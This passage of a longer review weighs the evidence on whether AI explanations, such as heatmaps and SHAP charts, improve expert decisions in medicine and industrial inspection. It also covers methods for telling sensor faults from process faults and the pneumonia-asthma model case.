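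Physicians may benefit even from explanations in ordinary language. DHInsights reports on a study in which a language model explained an AI system's diagnoses. Physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with the explanations and by 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with the explanations, their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. That matters for choosing an action, because a physician who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order another test before treating the patient.

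## The view that explanations add little to an accurate prediction

In the DHInsights report, physicians' accuracy improved at least as much with a prediction alone as with a prediction and an explanation. Sceptics consider this typical. They argue that most of the benefit of decision support comes from the prediction, and that developers should therefore focus on making models accurate and testing them thoroughly.

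Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made this case for medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argued that, for decisions about individual patients, the explanation methods of the time were unlikely to bring the clinician trust, transparency and reduction in bias that supporters had expected. They warned against requiring explanations for clinical use and recommended rigorous validation instead, both internal (on patients like those the model learned from) and external (on patients from elsewhere).

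The bioethicist Alex John London offers a related argument, which *“Just” accuracy?* summarises. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and patients lose nothing by it. What matters most is evidence that the treatment, or the model, gets good results. (The paper itself holds that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, but that is a different reason from helping a clinician to diagnose.)

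The model's accuracy also limits what an explanation can add. If experts would otherwise follow a model that is right 88 per cent of the time, an explanation can raise their accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, and only by helping them catch every error. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time, the limit is 2 points. An explanation can add more only if experts would otherwise reject correct predictions, or if the prediction does not answer the question they have to settle.

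### The average effect across experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study gave separate groups of people different kinds of help and counted their correct decisions. The tasks included judging whether a book review was positive, whether a borrower would repay a loan and whether a meal was high in fat.

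Because the studies used different tasks and scales, Haag converted each result into a standardized difference:

$$g\approx\frac{\bar x_{\text{explanation}}-\bar x_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups. Suppose technicians who see only predictions are right in 70 per cent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between technicians. The other group's average would be 75 per cent if the standardized difference were 0.5, and 70.9 per cent if it were 0.09.

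| Comparison | Standardized difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained prediction against no help** | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **Explained prediction against prediction alone** | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
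| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The two main results support the sceptics. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person given a prediction and an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person with no help about 64 per cent of the time. They would outscore someone given only the prediction about 53 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean the explanation had no benefit. The two averages come from different sets of comparisons, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of how much the prediction contributes.

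The benefit of explanations was also smaller in studies at low risk of bias, meaning those whose results were less likely to be distorted by flaws such as unclear randomisation or the removal of many participants from the analysis. In these studies, the difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Even the top of the interval, 0.14, would add only 1.4 points in the technicians' example. Judging from these studies, a large average benefit is unlikely.

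The average seems to hide few large effects in particular settings. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average barely changed, at 0.10, and most of the variation between the studies' results disappeared.

Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The evidence for this is weaker, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include both harm and a benefit larger than that of attributions. The studies therefore don't establish whether one type is better or all are equally good.

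### Clinicians with and without explanations

Few of the tasks in these studies resemble an expert's job, so trials with clinicians are a fairer test. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees to judge from 25 brain scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a common type of brain tumour, or a lower grade of the same type. They first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing the model's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap of the regions that had influenced it.

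An earlier study, *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* (2021), compared the same three conditions for eye doctors looking for a fungal infection of the cornea.

| Average accuracy | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, tumour grade | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Eye doctors, fungal infection | 89.4% | 93.3% | 94.2% |

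The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the neurosurgeons' 6.0-point gain and 3.9 points of the eye doctors' 4.8-point gain. The neurosurgeons' further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. After seeing the heatmap, they changed only 13 of 759 answers, nine of them for the better.

The order of the steps limited how much the heatmap could help. By the time the neurosurgeons saw it, they were about as accurate as the model, which was right on 88 per cent of the scans, so it could improve their accuracy much further only by helping them spot the model's errors. Jin and colleagues think it failed to do this because it marked regions without describing any clinical feature or giving a reason. Supporters of explanations in experts' own terms would make the same criticism.

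Studies of skin cancer have given mixed results on whether explanations improve diagnosis beyond predictions alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent, and explanations brought no significant further gain. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of diseased cases detected and the proportion of healthy cases cleared. A later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found a gain from 79.9 per cent with predictions alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations added. Thirty-four did better with explanations and 20 did worse.

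All these clinicians were making a diagnosis, but doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also have to choose an action, including how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose both doses for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses a model recommended, or the model's doses with a simple explanation of which readings had mattered most.

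Doctors who saw the model's recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who had no advice. With the explanation, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without the explanation. The explanation therefore did not increase the model's influence.

This result is weaker support for the sceptics than it seems. These patients had no agreed correct dose, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how far the advice shifted the doctors' prescriptions but not whether it improved them. An excellent explanation might persuade doctors to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, yet leave the average shift unchanged. The experiment is more informative about how to evaluate explanations. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained recommendations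 any more closely, which is a reason to distrust studies that rely on users' ratings, such as the one with the shopping-mall engineers.

Explanations of images have been studied most. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared a map with no explanation, 26 reported a benefit, 14 reported harm and 33 reported no effect, with many reporting more than one of these for different conditions or measures. About 9 per cent of the 68 studies involved experts in the subject of the images. The maps usually did not help medical specialists, and they did not help experts identifying mines in sonar images.

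The maps most consistently helped people who were looking for flaws in the model. One kind of map also helped experienced chess players choose their moves, but two other kinds made them play worse. Müller concludes that a map helps when the person needs to know where something is, because it shows only location.

More recent findings on clinicians are broadly similar. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a model, but the effect of attributions on decisions was less clear. In several studies, examples and explanations based on clinical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. This suggests that the type of explanation may matter more than Haag found, but Ud Din and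 colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile.

### Two experiments in which heatmaps helped

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from two preregistered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, workers at a Siemens factory were each asked to inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing components. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States were each asked to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the model's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area.

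| | Model alone | Person with score | Person with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory: balanced accuracy** | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective products found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Good products approved | 98.3% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| **Radiology: balanced accuracy** | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| X-rays without lesions cleared | 93.0% | 67.8% | 77.2% |

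(The figures for good products and for X-rays without lesions follow from the other two in each group.)

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists. The published standard errors give 95 per cent intervals of about 3.3 to 12.0 points and 1.1 to 8.3 points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the standardized differences were about 1.0 and 0.5, far above Haag's average of 0.09. The share of defects that factory workers found was 11.0 points higher with heatmaps, with an interval of about 3.6 to 18.4. Radiologists with heatmaps found no more lesions than those without, and their whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

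One reason for the larger effects is that the factory workers and radiologists had more room to improve. When they saw only the model's score, both groups did worse than the model alone, partly because they overruled many of its correct outputs. The factory workers rejected 6.5 per cent of correct outputs without heatmaps and 1.4 per cent with them. For the radiologists, the figures were 27.6 and 17.9 per cent. The neurosurgeons were already performing as well as their model before they saw an explanation.

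A sceptic could argue that the factory would have done almost as well by letting the model decide, or by convincing the workers that it was accurate. Jin and colleagues showed the neurosurgeons their model's test results before the first scan, and a heatmap may be an indirect way of convincing users that a model is accurate. The radiologists' results fit this interpretation. With heatmaps, they accepted more of the model's correct outputs but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent without heatmaps).

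The factory results don't fit this view, because workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9 per cent of the model's wrong outputs, compared with 86.4 per cent for workers without them. The heatmaps must therefore have done more than increase the workers' trust in the model. Letting the model decide would also be a poor choice in radiology, because it missed 28.6 per cent of the X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists missed only 9.6 per cent.

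An explanation's usefulness also depends on the question the expert has to answer. Each factory worker had a picture of a faultless product for comparison. If the heatmap marked a corner of the circuit board, the worker could look at that corner in both pictures and see whether a component was missing. Because the heatmap showed the worker where to check, it did not have to justify the score. A neurosurgeon cannot confirm a tumour's grade just by looking at a highlighted region, and an intensive-care doctor cannot tell from a list of influential readings whether a dose is right. This matches Müller's conclusion about location and supports the view that an explanation should show experts where to look.

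The factory experiment needs repeating, since it involved one shift of 48 workers at one site. The radiology result also conflicts with several medical studies in which heatmaps did not help. But factory workers took about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps, and the radiologists' speed did not differ significantly either. Even a small average gain may justify an explanation that adds so little time, provided that it does not mislead some of the experts.

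### When the prediction is not the answer

The main reply to the sceptics is that these studies cover only part of an expert's work. Haag included only classification tasks, in which people choose between set options and each choice is right or wrong. In the trials with clinicians and factory workers, the model had already given people an answer to their question. Neurosurgeons received a tumour grade, intensive-care doctors two doses and inspectors a product score. An explanation could only help them decide whether to accept that answer.

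The pump technician, by contrast, has to think of the possible faults, choose measurements that distinguish them, find the cause and decide on a repair. The model estimates the chance of a failure within thirty days, and even a perfect estimate would not show whether the bearing has cracked or someone has left a valve nearly shut. An explanation might help with any of the technician's steps, and a more accurate estimate would not make it redundant.

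At the semiconductor plant in Lenzburg, the analysis was useful for what the engineers learned from how the model worked. The predictions themselves were of no use, because the company already knew the yield of every batch in its records.

Sceptics can answer that developers should train models to predict what the expert needs to know. The data-centre model in *HardwareDx*, for example, predicts which repair to try first, and it shortened repair times. Where such a model is possible, its prediction gives the expert most of what they need, but a plant with few labelled failures cannot train one.

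Such a plant also cannot validate a model the way Ghassemi and colleagues recommend. Suppose a model raised an alarm before every recorded failure of one type of pump.

| Failures recorded, all detected | Lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 100 | 96% |

The model has caught all three failures so far, but it might still miss more than two in three in the long run. Technicians with so little evidence of its overall reliability have more reason to examine the grounds for each alarm. They might therefore want an explanation, but this does not show that existing kinds of explanation would help them.

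The evidence therefore has a gap that the reply does not fill. None of the trials in this section measured how long an expert took to find a fault, how often the first repair was right, or whether the fault came back. None tested whether experts who see explanations for months learn to recognise faults sooner. Haag excluded studies that showed people explanations only after a task, to help them learn for the next one. Müller found that using saliency maps as feedback during training improved people's later performance on tasks without the maps, which suggests that learning is worth measuring.

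A trial could also test the sceptics' advice about where to focus effort. A company with many similar machines could randomly assign each site the current model or a more accurate one, with or without explanations. It would spend equally on improving the model and developing the explanations. Technicians at every site would see the model's record of correct and false alarms, so that the explanations could not help merely by reassuring them that the model was reliable.

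For each alarm, the technicians would record what they found when they opened the machine. Researchers who did not know which group the site was in would judge whether the first repair had fixed the fault. They would also count the hours from alarm to confirmed fault, the healthy machines that technicians opened, the failures without an alarm and the faults that returned within three months. The more accurate model should reduce false alarms and missed failures, while explanations should mainly shorten the search and improve the choice of repair.

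The trial would have to be large if the benefit of explanations is as small as Haag's average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standardized difference of 0.09, researchers would need at least 1,900 repairs in each of two groups, and more if repairs at the same site tend to turn out alike. For a difference of 0.5, like that among the radiologists, they would need at least 63 repairs in each group. The *HardwareDx* trial included 2,567 repairs of a single type of machine, so a large data-centre operator could come close to the number needed to detect the smaller difference, but most factories could hope to detect only the larger one.

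## Which experts are helped by an explanation, and which are misled

All four views depend on what experts notice. An engineer given a short list has to dismiss the wrong entries, an engineer given a causal trace has to spot a missing arrow, and an engineer given evidence about several faults has to take the unwelcome evidence seriously. Even the sceptics assume that people can tell when to follow a prediction that comes without an explanation.

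Zhao, Castelle and Turkay (2025) studied ball-bearing diagnosis through interviews. Their results suggest that practical experience and domain knowledge should be considered separately rather than grouped as "expertise". People with both understood the explanations but relied on them less. People with experience but less knowledge were more easily misled. Those with knowledge but little experience trusted the explanations and struggled to use them.

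With the pump, for example, a technician who has replaced hundreds of bearings may recognise a bad one by its sound without knowing why a crack in the outer ring should produce a peak at 108 Hz. If the model reports a cracked ring but the largest share in the chart is for 120 Hz, that technician couldn't calculate the expected frequency and notice the mismatch. A new graduate could, but may not know that the sensor on this pump often works loose, or which measurement to take next.

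Interviews are a good way to learn why people trust or reject an explanation, but they are much weaker evidence of how often each kind of expert goes wrong. To establish that an explanation misled someone, researchers need cases with known faults and a comparison with what similar people decide without the explanation. People's reports of their own reliance can't replace this evidence, as the intensive-care doctors' ratings showed. Experience and knowledge also tend to grow together, so people who have only one may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as age or job.

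### Data scientists reading SHAP charts

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 data scientists and watched them use explanations. They classed 12 as experts and 11 as novices, based on a test of AI knowledge and questions about their work. Each participant thought aloud while exploring records of the Titanic's passengers with a model that predicted who survived, a set of SHAP charts and a short tutorial. The participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model's outputs and explanations.

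The novices moved quickly from the data to the SHAP output, read each chart closely and built a story around it. The experts began with the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses, then either used SHAP to check them or ignored it and wrote their own code. Yet the novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2 per cent, and the two groups were almost equally confident.

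That gap is about two thirds of one question. Given the reported spread of scores, a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour, so the result does not show that novices understood the model better. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices scored higher because they had inspected every chart and remembered more, while the experts had skimmed. Remembering what a chart showed is also easier than finding out what is wrong with a machine.

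One novice recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and then judged that a single prediction fitted this pattern. On the Titanic, women survived far more often. Several experts instead blamed SHAP when the charts showed signs that the model had overfitted to a few odd records, and they took this as a reason to use SHAP less. Only two recognised that the problem was in the data or the model and that the charts had helped to reveal it.

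These participants were between 21 and 30 years old, and their expertise was in building models, not in a monitored system. A maintenance engineer with thirty years of experience with pumps may never have seen a SHAP chart. Such an engineer might trust the chart as readily as a novice but hold on to a first hypothesis as firmly as an expert, though the study cannot show whether that happens.

### Seniority and specialty

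Physicians working outside their specialty are more like an engineer facing an unfamiliar machine. In an experiment on reading X-rays, 222 physicians received correct diagnostic advice, sometimes with the relevant area marked on the image. The marks made physicians in internal and emergency medicine about as accurate as radiologists. The marks had no significant effect on radiologists overall, although they seemed to help radiologists on the most difficult case. How much an explanation helps may therefore depend more on how hard the case is for the physician than on the physician's specialty.

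In the experiment, some physicians were told that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human. Marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 for advice labeled as human and by about 1.3 for advice labeled as AI, though this difference could be due to chance. More importantly, all the advice was correct, so the experiment did not test the effect of wrong advice. Physicians who gain most from a correct mark might also lose most from a wrong one, because they have less knowledge of their own to check it against.

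*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) concludes that explanations matter more to less experienced clinicians and matter less as people become familiar with a tool. It draws on interviews with 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about a model that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Many people who design such tools also expect junior staff to need explanations most.

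There is little evidence for this. Only two of the 14 interviewees said that experience affects the need for explanations, and the quotation Rahman and colleagues give is from a senior nurse talking about junior staff. Six mentioned the complexity of the patient's condition or of the decision. The sample included only three junior clinicians, and every prediction in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews could not show whether junior or senior staff would notice a false alarm sooner.

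Experience can also help people use an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 16 clinicians in which similar past cases improved accuracy, particularly among specialists. Specialists may have benefited more because they can tell which resemblances matter. A pump technician would need the same skill to notice that an earlier pump with similar readings was running at a quite different load.

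Some experts don't act on the display, so it neither helps nor misleads them. In a hospital trial covered by the same review, 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions with heatmaps while working with real patients, and they did not change their diagnoses.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A model can correctly detect a fault but highlight the wrong location. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) tested this in two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants decided whether moulds contained faulty bars. They always saw the model's classification, and in half of each experiment they also saw highlights on the areas it was based on.

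The highlights made people faster. They helped when the model had detected the fault and the highlight was on it, but did harm when a highlight marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere. Eye-movement recordings suggest that the harm arose because people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the fault less often. The size of the effect varied widely between individuals.

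A bad explanation can also lead an expert to reject a correct output. Suppose a model correctly classes a mould as faulty but highlights a bar with no defect. An inspector might check that bar, see nothing wrong and approve the mould. This error differs from over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong, so a study that measures only over-reliance would miss it.

Whether highlights pay off overall depends on how often they are misplaced. Let *g* be the gain in detection when the highlight is on the fault, *c* the loss when it is elsewhere, and *q* the share of faults with a misplaced highlight. The highlights help on average if

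$$q<\frac{g}{g+c}$$

Suppose inspectors find 80 per cent of faults without highlights, 92 per cent with a correct highlight and 50 per cent with a misplaced one. A correct highlight adds 12 points and a misplaced one takes away 30, so highlights help on average as long as fewer than 29 per cent are misplaced. If 10 per cent are misplaced, inspectors find 87.8 per cent of faults, which is still better than without highlights. But if the misplaced highlights fall on every fault of one rare kind and on no others, inspectors miss half of those faults, compared with a fifth without highlights. The average doesn't show this, and the rare faults may be the ones that most need a person's attention.

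Factory workers in the Siemens experiment were more accurate with heatmaps, which does not conflict with the results of the chocolate experiments. A highlight that is usually right can improve inspection overall and still make people less likely to find a fault outside the highlighted area.

### When the model's output is wrong

Ud Din and colleagues note in their review that 31 per cent of the changes prompted by explanations in the neurosurgeons' study were incorrect, a figure now often used as a warning about explanations. It represents 4 changes out of 13, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 61 per cent. When the surgeons saw the prediction without a heatmap, 8 of their 44 changes (18 per cent) were wrong. The numbers are too small to show that the heatmap made changes less reliable.

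The surgeons' full set of answers is more informative. There were only two grades to choose from, so when a surgeon and the model were both wrong on a scan, they had given the same answer.

| Surgeons' wrong answers | Alone | After the prediction | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model was wrong (89 answers) | 39 | 47 | 46 |
| Where the model was right (670 answers) | 94 | 58 | 54 |

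In these counts from Jin and colleagues, the prediction led surgeons to switch from a correct answer to the model's wrong one eight times, and the heatmap did so twice more. The heatmap also led surgeons to abandon the model's wrong answer three times. In the other two harmful changes after the heatmap, surgeons abandoned a correct answer that the model had also given. Over-reliance therefore came mostly from the prediction, and the heatmap did almost nothing to reduce it.

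Other experiments with clinicians found similar results. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave some clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model. The predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. In an experiment described by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. People had designed those explanations by hand, so they did not fail because an explanation method produced poor output.

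Newer research has not settled the matter, partly because few studies test it. Of the 51 studies of medical imaging in the 2026 review, only six explicitly measured whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to slow people down or make them compare alternatives. One gave ten clinicians contrasting evidence for and against a diagnosis, much as Miller proposes. The other was the study of similar past cases in which specialists gained most.

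One of the studies that found harm is hard to interpret. Ud Din and colleagues report that ten clinicians complied with the model 86 per cent of the time, but they describe this in one place as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases and in another as compliance with predictions across all types of explanation. The figure would be alarming if it covered only misclassified cases, but it could be harmless if it included correct predictions too. Clinicians who accepted every correct prediction and rejected every wrong one would comply 86 per cent of the time with a model that was right 86 per cent of the time.

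### How an expert comes to miss the error

The best-supported mechanism is that highlights draw attention away from everything else. The chocolate experiments tracked people's eye movements and linked this shift in attention to missed faults. Both experiments used pictures, and neither tested charts of sensor readings. A bar chart of Shapley shares might have the same effect, leading a technician to measure vibration and never check the discharge valve. Experts also don't seem to look harder at an explanation when they most need to. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

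A second mechanism is that people use explanations to confirm a first guess. Twelve of the 14 intensive-care clinicians told Rahman and colleagues in some form that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. The more experienced data scientists often stopped consulting the charts once they felt they understood enough. Jin and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons on each scan whether they wanted to see the explanation, and they were more likely to want it when the prediction contradicted their own answer.

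Looking at an explanation mainly after a disagreement is efficient, but it doesn't help when the expert and the model make the same mistake. In 39 of the 89 cases where the model was wrong, the surgeons had already made the same mistake by themselves. Anyone who checked only disagreements would have examined none of those 39. A matching explanation may also make a wrong first guess harder to give up, but this is conjecture. In one study in the review, explanations raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones, but it involved only six clinicians.

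The third mechanism, the effort of checking, has the least direct evidence from experts. Naqvi and colleagues cite earlier research in which over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the task, the clarity of the explanation and people's incentives, and in which well-designed explanations made checking easier. The mechanism is plausible because skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose a model names the wrong fault in 5 per cent of alarms and each error wastes four hours of a technician's time. Following the model without checking then wastes an average of 12 minutes per alarm. If a reliable check takes 20 minutes, skipping it saves time on average. If the explanation shows which vibration peak to look for and this cuts the check to 5 minutes, checking every alarm saves time instead.

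This could explain part of what Zhao, Castelle and Turkay found, although nobody has tested it. Someone with both knowledge and experience may be able to do a check in a minute, because they know what the peak should be and how to measure it. Someone with only experience can take the measurement but may not know which value would be evidence against the model, so an explanation that gives the expected frequency would help them. Someone with only knowledge knows the value but may need an hour to get a clean recording from a running pump, so an explanation that shows where to attach the sensor would help them.

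## Whether the fault lies in the system, the sensor or the model

The chart for the pump's alarm shows large shares for vibration and bearing temperature. The cause could be a cracked ring, a defective sensor unit that measures both, or a model that learned to treat harmless readings as signs of damage. The chart could look the same in all three cases. A technician who guesses wrong may dismantle a healthy pump, or replace a good sensor while the ring keeps cracking.

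Checks outside the explanation can separate these possibilities.

| | Damaged machine | Faulty sensor | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do related sensors agree? | Yes, a handheld meter gives the same reading | No | Yes, and together they describe a healthy machine |
| Does the pattern obey physics? | Yes, the damage has its usual effects elsewhere | No, the reading changes without its usual effects | The readings do, but the model's use of them may not |
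| Does it persist on another machine? | No, healthy pumps cause no alarm | Only if the sensor moves there too | Yes, healthy pumps in the same conditions cause alarms |
| Corrective action | Repair the machine | Refasten, recalibrate or replace the sensor | Edit or retrain the model |

No single check is decisive. Interference on a shared cable can make several sensors give wrong readings at the same time. The blocked lubricator in the original example could damage every pump it feeds, so alarms on neighbouring pumps would not prove the model wrong. A faulty model can also miss real damage, leaving no alarm to investigate.

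### Separating wrong readings from changes in the process

In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken turn the physics check into a method called CALI. They give every quantity a true value $x_j^*$ and a recorded value $x_j$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Normal:}\quad & x_j^*=f_j(\text{true values of its causes})+u_j, & x_j&=x_j^*\\
\text{Process change:}\quad & x_j^*=o_j, & x_j&=x_j^*\\
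\text{Wrong reading:}\quad & x_j^*=f_j(\text{true values of its causes})+u_j, & x_j&=o_j
\end{aligned}$$

Here $f_j$ is the normal relation between a quantity and its causes, $u_j$ is random variation, and $o_j$ is a value unrelated to those causes. Quantities further along the causal graph respond to the true value, so a process change spreads to them but a wrong reading does not.

In the chemical reactor, each unit of missing cooling water raises the temperature by 2, and pressure rises by the same amount as temperature. The water is 1 unit short and the thermometer shows 10 above normal. If the reactor really is that hot, pressure should also be about 10 above normal. If the thermometer is wrong, the true temperature and the pressure are probably both about 2 above normal. A pressure reading of 2.5 above normal would suggest that the thermometer is wrong. A real jump in temperature could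 also fit if a second fault cancelled its effect on pressure, but CALI penalises every additional fault, so the explanation with only a wrong thermometer reading scores better.

CALI does not need separate records of healthy operation. It estimates the normal relations with a form of regression that a few bad records hardly affect. It then starts by treating every record as normal and adds a fault only where doing so improves the fit by more than the penalty.

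The method needs a causal graph without loops. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the variables, that faults are rare and independent, and that nothing in the system acts on the reading. The last assumption is false in many plants. If a controller responds to the faulty thermometer by opening the cooling valve, the reactor actually cools and the pressure falls, so the wrong reading affects the rest of the plant much as a real change would.

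When a variable is at the end of a causal chain, no amount of data from the existing sensors can show whether the fault is in its sensor or in the system. For example, if the plant measures nothing that pressure affects, a high pressure reading looks the same whether the gauge or the vessel is at fault. To tell which, the engineer needs a second gauge or a measurement of something that pressure affects.

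Suhr and colleagues tested CALI on a laboratory light tunnel with a known causal graph. Given that graph, CALI's top candidates included 87 per cent of the faulty variables for medium disturbances and 90 per cent for strong ones. Removing 20 arrows lowered these figures by 15 and 10 percentage points, while adding 20 false arrows made almost no difference. An engineer who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph may therefore do better to include it when the aim is to locate a fault. CALI did worse with a graph that an algorithm had learned from the data, in which only 10 to 14 per cent of the arrows were right. For strong disturbances, SHAP applied to an ordinary anomaly detector did better than CALI with the learned graph and about as well as CALI with the correct one, although SHAP does not distinguish a bad reading from a real change.

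Locating a fault can be much harder than identifying its type. On measurements of proteins and lipids in immune cells, where the disturbances were weak, CALI with the accepted graph located only 19 per cent of the faulty variables. It identified the right type for 86 per cent of those it located, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. For very large disturbances in simulated data, a simple rule classified faults as well as CALI did. The rule attributes the fault to the reading if none of the variable's direct effects is abnormal, and a technician could apply it without software. But the researchers made their wrong readings by overwriting correct values, so these tests did not include a sensor that drifted slowly or came loose.

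They also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips from January 2015. One record gave a distance of 9.4 miles for a 0.2-minute trip, which is more than three times the speed of sound. The fare was $2.50 and the pick-up and drop-off points were almost identical, so CALI attributed the anomaly to the recorded distance. It classed a $52 fare for a 1.8-mile trip as a process change, and the trip's metadata confirmed that the flat fare for Kennedy airport applied. Nothing had gone wrong on that trip, so an expert still has to decide whether a process change is a fault.

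A third record shows a $220 fare for a trip of under a minute, with a matching tip and total. CALI classed this as a process change too, and Suhr and colleagues suggest possible fraud. A mistyped fare could produce the same record if the payment system calculated the tip and total from it. The researchers chose these examples from the cases where CALI was most confident, so the examples don't show how often it is right.

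### A model that rated asthma as protective

A model can be at fault even when every reading is correct. The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

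*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed admission.

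The project could have repaired this error in the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other similar errors they contained. It instead chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but had a single weight for asthma that anyone could change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project:

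$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features. Doctors can view every term as a graph. The model gave a patient who died a higher predicted risk than one who survived 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression and 84.6 per cent for a random forest, so it was readable without being less accurate than either.

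Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model's curve for heart rate led the researchers to a quirk in the records. The curve was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and they found that the records contained no rates in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

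An expert can edit a term without retraining the model. Suppose a patient's other terms give a 10 per cent risk of death and the asthma term subtracts 0.4 from the sum, which lowers the prediction to 6.9 per cent. Setting the asthma term to zero returns the prediction to 10 per cent, and changing it to +0.4 raises the prediction to 14.2 per cent. Choosing the new value takes medical knowledge, because the records contain little information about patients with asthma who did not get intensive care.

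Ordinary test data could not confirm the edit. Most test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so the repaired model might look less accurate. More generally, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that test data often contain the same misleading patterns as training data.

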